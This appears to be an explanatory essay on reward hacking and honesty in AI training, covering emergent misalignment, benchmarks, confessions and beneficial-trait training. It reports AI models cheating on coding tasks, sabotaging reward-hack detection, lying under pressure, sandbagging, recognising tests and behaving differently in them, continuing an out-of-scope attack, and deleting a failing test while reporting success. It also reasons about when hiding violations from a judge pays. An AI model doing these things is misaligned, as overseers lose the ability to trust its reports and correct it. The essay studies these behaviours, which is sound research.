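A reward-seeking model should misbehave only where it expects a reward, and a model that has learned only a narrow trick should not misbehave more broadly. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study from November 2025, reports behavior that neither policy explains well. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a model ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through invented documents or in the prompt. They then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models and where these cheats worked.

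The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests that had nothing to do with passing coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, and about half of its responses to questions about its goals contained deceptive reasoning. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. None of this would have earned it a reward in the original coding tasks.

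The result depended on how the training instructions described the cheating. When they called it acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but mostly didn't misbehave elsewhere. This suggests that when a model is rewarded for cheating that it understands to be wrong, rather than permitted, it may become more willing to do wrong in general. Understanding the norm can therefore make the side effects of a bad reward worse.

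When researchers tried to repeat the finding with open-weight models, the models reliably learned to cheat, but broader misbehaviour appeared in only some training runs. Where it appeared, it was often limited to one or two of the tests. In one project, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 learned a wide range of exploits and used some of them on new coding tasks, yet showed almost no other misbehaviour. Telling the models that cheating was completely unacceptable, while continuing to reward it, didn't change this.

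o3 is another case where the broader change didn't appear. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports on the same training run that Højmark and colleagues studied. The model reasoned more and more about graders and often misbehaved in tests, but its reasoning never resembled that of a malicious character. It also gave no bad answers in some of the tests that Anthropic had used. Successful reward hacking was very rare during that run, however, so it wasn't a close repetition of Anthropic's experiment.

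Learning to cheat can thus make a model behave worse in general, but nobody can yet predict when it will. The outcome seems to depend on the model and on how it first learns about the cheats. Anthropic's model read about them or was told about them in the prompt, while the two models in the open-weight project discovered them by trial and error.

### Accuracy and honesty

Better models know more, but this does not necessarily make them more honest. A model is *accurate* if its beliefs are true and *honest* if it says what it believes. Someone who wrongly thinks a train leaves at nine, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. Rewarding correct answers selects for accuracy, and selects for honesty only where a lie would count as a wrong answer.

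Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked a model a factual question several times in a neutral way and counted a consistent answer as its belief. They then gave the model a task where a false answer would be convenient, such as writing a press statement. They counted an answer that contradicted the model's belief as a lie, and recorded evasive answers separately.

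None of the leading models with reported results was clearly honest in more than 46 percent of the 1,500 situations. The share of lies ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but somewhat less honest (−0.60).

Part of the negative correlation may come from instruction following, so it doesn't mean that scale makes models want to deceive people. Some of the situations involve a request to write something misleading for somebody else to read, and more capable models are generally better at following instructions. If that explains part of the correlation, training for one valuable skill has made models less honest without anyone intending it. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores aren't a guide to current ones.

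Newer results on scale are more favourable. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) found that among models below about 3.5 billion parameters, those better at reasoning tended to be less truthful. Above that size the relationship reversed, and across 34 leading models from ten companies the correlation between reasoning ability and truthfulness was 0.72. The size at which the relationship reversed depended on the training data and methods.

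Amin's finding is good evidence that capability and truthfulness need not conflict. It is weaker evidence about honesty, because a model that knows more can give fewer false answers without being any less willing to lie. A correlation across companies also can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of the companies' other choices. For example, a company that builds strong models may also work harder to make them truthful.

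*Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models were more likely to choose the honest option if they reasoned before answering. This supports the hope that reasoning makes models more honest, at least when they have no strong incentive to lie. But in the o3 promise test, the late version also reasoned before acting, and it sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that it was about to deceive the supervisor.

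*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models would give up correct answers under pressure from users, and the more capable ones didn't resist better. The reasoning model o3 gave in 18 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 had accepted most claims as true from the start, so it had less room to become more agreeable, and six models are too few to establish a trend.

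### Why visible cheating has fallen

The strongest evidence for the hope is that the newest models cheat much less. Gray Swan's comparison in December 2026 found very low rates for the best of them. Ozer and colleagues used the same tasks for every version, so their results show when the change happened. These are the average shares of attempts in which each family's models cheated:

| Model family | Released before July 2026 | Released since July 2026 | Newest version tested |
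|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 68% | Under 1% | 0% |
| GPT | 94% | 51% | 0% |
| Gemini | 86% | 67% | 13% |
| Qwen | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 52% | 43% |
| Kimi | 85% | 93% | 90% |

Among the versions released before July 2026, later models in the same family cheated more. If honesty were a by-product of capability, cheating should have fallen gradually as models improved. In several families, it later fell suddenly. Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80 percent of its attempts, and Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated in 2 percent. Kimi's models also became more capable over the period, but the newest one still cheated 90 percent of the time.

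Within a single company, capability and good behaviour can still go together. Anthropic's own assessment of Sonnet 5 rated it below the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models on alignment, which agrees with the results above. *Truthgate*, however, found no steady relationship between capability and cheating among the three Claude 5.5 models. Anthropic also decides how to train each model, so these comparisons can't show that greater capability itself caused better behaviour.

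A second explanation is that developers began to select against cheating. This would account for the sudden drops and the differences between companies. It is also consistent with Weco's AIDE², where reward hacking fell when hidden grades decided which rewrites survived. Ozer and colleagues note that the drops came after developers and others had published studies of reward hacking in leading models. But they did not know how the companies trained these models, and they picked July 2026 as the dividing line after seeing the data.

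If this explanation is right, models should have improved most on the kinds of cheating that developers measure. There are some signs of this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in the 60 attempts that Ozer and colleagues gave it, yet *Truthgate* found enough cheating by a Sonnet model of the same generation to test ways of reducing it. Anthropic reports substantial progress on its older tests, in which models had resorted to blackmail, but its newer case studies include agents that altered records or hid a code change.

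The third possibility is that newer models recognise tests and behave better in them, as Claude Fable 5.2 seemed to do in peralice's experiment. But *SurvAIval* (2026) cites an experiment in which telling one model that the user would later check its work raised its rate of scheming by up to 25 percentage points.

OpenAI's results for o3 show that it can be hard to choose between the second and third explanations. Before safety training, the model misbehaved in 95 percent of attempts at the test about falsifying reports, and in 55 percent it reasoned about graders or oversight. In the released model, these rates were 0.7 and 2.7 percent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In another test, which gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose, misbehaviour rose from 1.7 percent before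 safety training to 10.8 percent in the released model.

The two explanations make different predictions. If training has made the newest models care about doing the task honestly, their behaviour should hardly change when their beliefs about the grader change, and they should have a small grader gap on tests like the one about promises. Reports from ordinary work should also improve about as much as benchmark scores. If the models have mainly learned what graders reward, their grader gap should stay large even if their cheating rate is very low.

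Redwood warns that developers could also lose the evidence they need to tell whether a model is seeking reward. Training against every visible sign of reward-seeking may remove the motive, or it may only select for models in which the motive is harder to notice. Keeping some good measurements out of training would let developers check which had happened. But Redwood thinks a company in a race may dislike the results and then be tempted to train on those measurements too.

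## Putting honesty and safety into the score

Selection spreads honesty only if honest variants score higher, so the direct fix is to include honesty in the score. Penalties for wrong answers and for misaligned persuasion already do this, but each covers only one kind of task, and nobody can write a separate penalty for every way of misleading people. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards that also affect behavior in cases they don't cover.

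### Rewarding good conduct

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which reports what happens when part of a model's training rewards good conduct directly. They chose fifteen "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about risks.

A language model wrote the training conversations. For each one, it received a trait description and one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering, and had to invent a realistic situation in which neither ordinary helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be good enough. In one example, important visitors will tour a warehouse in 50 minutes, and the director wants its robots' status lights to look brighter. That requires a software update, and most of the 620 robots are busy.

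Each conversation had its own scoring criteria. To score well, an answer about the robots had to recommend the least risky plan that would work, limit any update to a few robots that were charging, say when to abort, and state that some risk remained. A plan to update the whole fleet would score badly, even if it pleased the director.

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two copies of a model with equal computing power. They trained the first only on OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning tasks. For the second, they replaced 5 percent of those tasks with the new conversations. The second copy scored 0.607 on unseen conversations of the same kind, compared with 0.406 for the first.

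It also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking and health advice, among other things. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, as were three declines. The model didn't lose skill at ordinary work, and its success rate on a software engineering test rose from 23.4 to 30.5 percent.

A further experiment shows that the improvement came from the reward and not merely from exposure to difficult situations. The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That copy didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the copy rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven.

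#### How far the gains spread

The most surprising result came from a model whose beneficial-trait conversations were all about health. It beat the standard model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. On a test with impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400, compared with 0.136 for the standard model. That score is still poor, but the improvement is large given that the extra training contained no code. Another model, trained without health or science conversations, also got better at health advice.

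This looks like the reverse of what happened to Anthropic's model, which learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that many kinds of good and bad conduct depend on a few general tendencies, and that training in one domain can shift them.

Their evidence for such tendencies is real but modest. They compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations of alignment and found an average correlation between two evaluations of only 0.107, when chance would have given close to zero. Even the scores on two tests of reward hacking weren't closely correlated. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that does well on one such test will do well on another.

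A model can also look safer by refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday conversations. But refusals don't explain most of the gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both models answered, the model with beneficial-trait training still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

#### Under adversarial pressure

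The researchers next tried to make the models behave badly. They put instructions at the start of conversations telling each model to play a certain character, such as a careless medical adviser. These are the average scores on five health and mental health evaluations:

| Character in the instructions | Standard training | With beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Careless medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
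| Source of harmful mental health advice | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The training made the model harder to push towards harmful answers, but it responded to helpful instructions about as much as the standard model did.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained models to give bad medical advice. The model with beneficial-trait training got worse at health questions, but its scores on three broader tests of conduct fell by only about 0.10 on average, versus 0.36 for a comparison model. The comparison model hadn't had any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might provide the same protection, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

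### Confessions

Another method, described in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), leaves the task reward unchanged and adds a second reward for an honest report. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a *confession*. The model lists everything its answer should have done, including what the user only implied, and says whether the answer did each thing. It also mentions any doubts and difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone.

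The score for the confession never affects the reward for the answer. To see why this matters, suppose a model has cheated on a task worth 1 point, an honest report is worth another 0.5, and a false denial fools the evaluator 80 percent of the time.

With a single combined reward, a model that admits cheating loses the point for the task and gets 0.5. A model that denies it gets 1.5 if the evaluator believes the denial and 0 otherwise, which averages 1.2, so training teaches the model to hide its cheating. With separate rewards, the model keeps the point for the task whatever it says afterwards. Confessing then adds 0.5 and denying adds only 0.4 on average, so training favors honesty even though the evaluator is no better at spotting lies.

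Honesty has the advantage whenever the evaluator accepts true confessions more often than false ones. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) think this will usually be the case because a model that cheated can show exactly how it did it. Checking one admitted fault is much easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

The arrangement rewards a model for cheating and rewards it again for confessing. The second reward trains only the confession, so it shouldn't encourage cheating, but it doesn't discourage it either. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to find bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

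#### What the confessions revealed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations meant to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction without confessing in 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke instructions. If it did so in a fifth of cases, that share would be about 22 percent. According to OpenAI, when the model didn't confess, it had nearly always misunderstood the instructions or failed to notice a mistake.

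Another experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its length, and the judge often accepted this. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until they reported nearly all of the model's failures. The judge could apparently recognise a wrong word count once a confession had identified it.

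In later tests, Barak and colleagues found that training mainly changed what the model said when it had misbehaved. It became more likely to state that it had failed and less likely to say it was unsure. The exception was a test in which developers wouldn't release the model if it scored above 50 percent, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. Barak and colleagues treat most of these responses as borderline cases. But developers would probably most want to know the reason, since deliberate mistakes call for a different response than ordinary ones.

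Confessions cover only what the model reports or the developer asks about. A model's written reasoning can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, and in many of Barak and colleagues' comparisons a monitor did better with the reasoning than with the confession. But confessions still worked when the model answered without written reasoning, so they may become more useful if future models write down less of their reasoning.

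#### When hiding still pays

The argument for confessions is weakest when a violation is hard to understand. Suppose a model has subtly distorted an analysis. The judge has a 2 percent chance of noticing this unaided, and a 10 percent chance of misunderstanding a true confession and marking it wrong. The model then scores better by confessing only to something minor. As models take on work that their judges can't follow, this could be true of more violations.

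Developers can also undo the separation when they choose which model to release. If they pick the candidate that confesses to the fewest violations, they may pick the one that hides the most. It would be safer to use confessions to find and repair faulty tests, and to compare candidates by other means.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two roles further by putting the honest reporter in additional weights, which are switched off while the main model answers. Training the reporter therefore can't change the main model's behaviour. OpenAI's method trains the same weights for both roles, so in theory, learning to confess could make the model worse at its tasks. Keeping the weights separate avoids that risk, but it also means that training the reporter can't make the main model's answers more honest.

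### Permitting the exploit

Anthropic's study of cheating on coding tasks suggests another approach, called *inoculation prompting*, which is to describe the exploits as acceptable in the training instructions. This mostly kept the misbehaviour from spreading beyond those tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wichers and others, who found that models told to misbehave during training were less likely to do so later without being told to.

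Cheating earns the same reward with or without permission, but permission seems to change what else the model learns from being rewarded. One explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of characters from human writing, and training then strengthens the characters that would do what earns the reward. Someone who cheats after being forbidden to may well be dishonest in other ways, while someone who exploits a bug with permission is more like a software tester.

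The model may instead learn only to link bad behaviour to the special instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide broader misbehaviour behind "contextual triggers", so that it appears only in certain settings. Such a model could pass ordinary tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles the ones used in training. Developers should therefore include such prompts in their tests, even if no user seems likely to write them.

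If a developer knows about an exploit, closing it is better than permitting it, because a model trained with permission still learns how to cheat. Permission is most useful against loopholes that nobody has found yet. Permission to cheat may matter less for models like gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which showed almost no broader misbehaviour even when the instructions forbade cheating.

### Honesty or the appearance of honesty

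A score for honesty is also a metric. The grader judges honesty from what a model writes, and a model can learn to write in a way that looks honest. If honest behaviour and skill at appearing honest both raise the score, selection will favour both, just as it favoured both quality and exploit in the worked example.

One of OpenAI's training conversations shows how easily this could happen. A user writing about turmeric and Crohn's disease says they can't find a clinical trial the assistant mentioned earlier. The marking criteria reward the assistant for clearly retracting the claim. A truthful model would retract it, but so would a sycophantic model that backs down whenever a user objects. The same conversation would tell them apart if the trial were real, because the truthful model should then stand by its claim. A training set needs both versions, or it may reward models for giving in.

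A similar test would work for confessions. Developers could compare tasks where the judge can detect the cheating with tasks where the developers know of a way to cheat but the judge doesn't. A model that confesses to 95 percent of its cheats in both groups is probably reporting what it did. If the rate drops to 30 percent when the judge can't detect the cheat, the model is fitting its confessions to what the judge can detect. OpenAI's experiment with word counts isn't a full test of this, because the judge read the confession and could be guided by it.

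The spread of good behaviour from health to code is evidence that the model learned more than stock phrases for medical conversations, which would hardly reduce cheating on programming tasks. But a model that had learned to do whatever graders of good conduct reward could also improve on all these evaluations, since each has such a grader. Measuring the grader gap before and after beneficial-trait training would help test this explanation. If the gap stayed large while the scores rose, much of the improvement would depend on what the model believed about graders.

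Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real ChatGPT traffic or similar sources, which gives a model less reason to suspect a test. The model with beneficial-trait training did better on 14 of them, so its good behaviour wasn't confined to artificial questions. But the average gain on the 16 was 3.6 points, while the overall average of 9.1 implies a gain of about 11.5 on the other 37. The model may behave better when a question looks like a test, or the evaluations based on real data may have left less room for improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't rule out that recognising tests played some part.

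None of these checks stays informative if developers train on it. A model trained to score well on the MASK benchmark, for example, could learn to tell the same lie both under pressure and when asked neutrally. Developers therefore have to leave some honesty tests out of training, as with the hidden grades that decide which rewritten agents to keep.

### Narrower tasks and simpler metrics

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) proposes reducing the need for such scores by asking less of each model. He argues that AI companies are creating "distorted intelligence" by training models on imperfect metrics such as approval, engagement and completed tasks. Each time, they adjust the weights of the whole model, so teaching it one skill may change its behaviour elsewhere in ways that nobody can foresee.

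Acemoglu sees this in the attack on Hugging Face, where one of OpenAI's agents noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." He proposes confining models to clearly defined domains, such as legal work, and using simpler metrics that are harder to game.

There is a good case for narrower tasks. A model that only reviews contracts has fewer ways to do harm, and its developers have a better chance of listing what matters. If it learns to cheat, the habit can't spread to a medical assistant with separate weights. Anthropic's results also support the worry that training on one task can damage behaviour on others, although Acemoglu only suspects that the general explanation is correct.

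Simplicity is less clearly an advantage. The average speed of Sims's creatures was a very simple metric, and they could score well on it just by falling over. For legal work, a program could check that every case cited in a brief exists. That would stop a model from inventing cases, but the model could still cite real ones that don't support its argument. A metric that also checked for this would be harder to game but more complicated.

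Narrow training would also give up the benefits that spread between domains. Training on OpenAI's health conversations made a general model cheat less on code, which couldn't happen if health and programming had separate models. Each model would need its own training in good conduct. Acemoglu considers it more realistic to build specialised applications that use only some of a general model's abilities. These applications could limit what the model can do, but it would still have the habits it learned in general training.

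The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, objects that keeping AI in safe domains would hold back experimentation and discovery. Gans argues that many current uses exist because people could try general models on whatever they liked, and that strict limits would leave that freedom to a few organisations. He would rather deal with problems as they arise, as societies do with people, who also have distortions.

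That works when someone notices the problem in time. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the flattery was obvious to anyone who used it. But when an agent deletes a failed test and reports success, the user has no reason to complain until something breaks.
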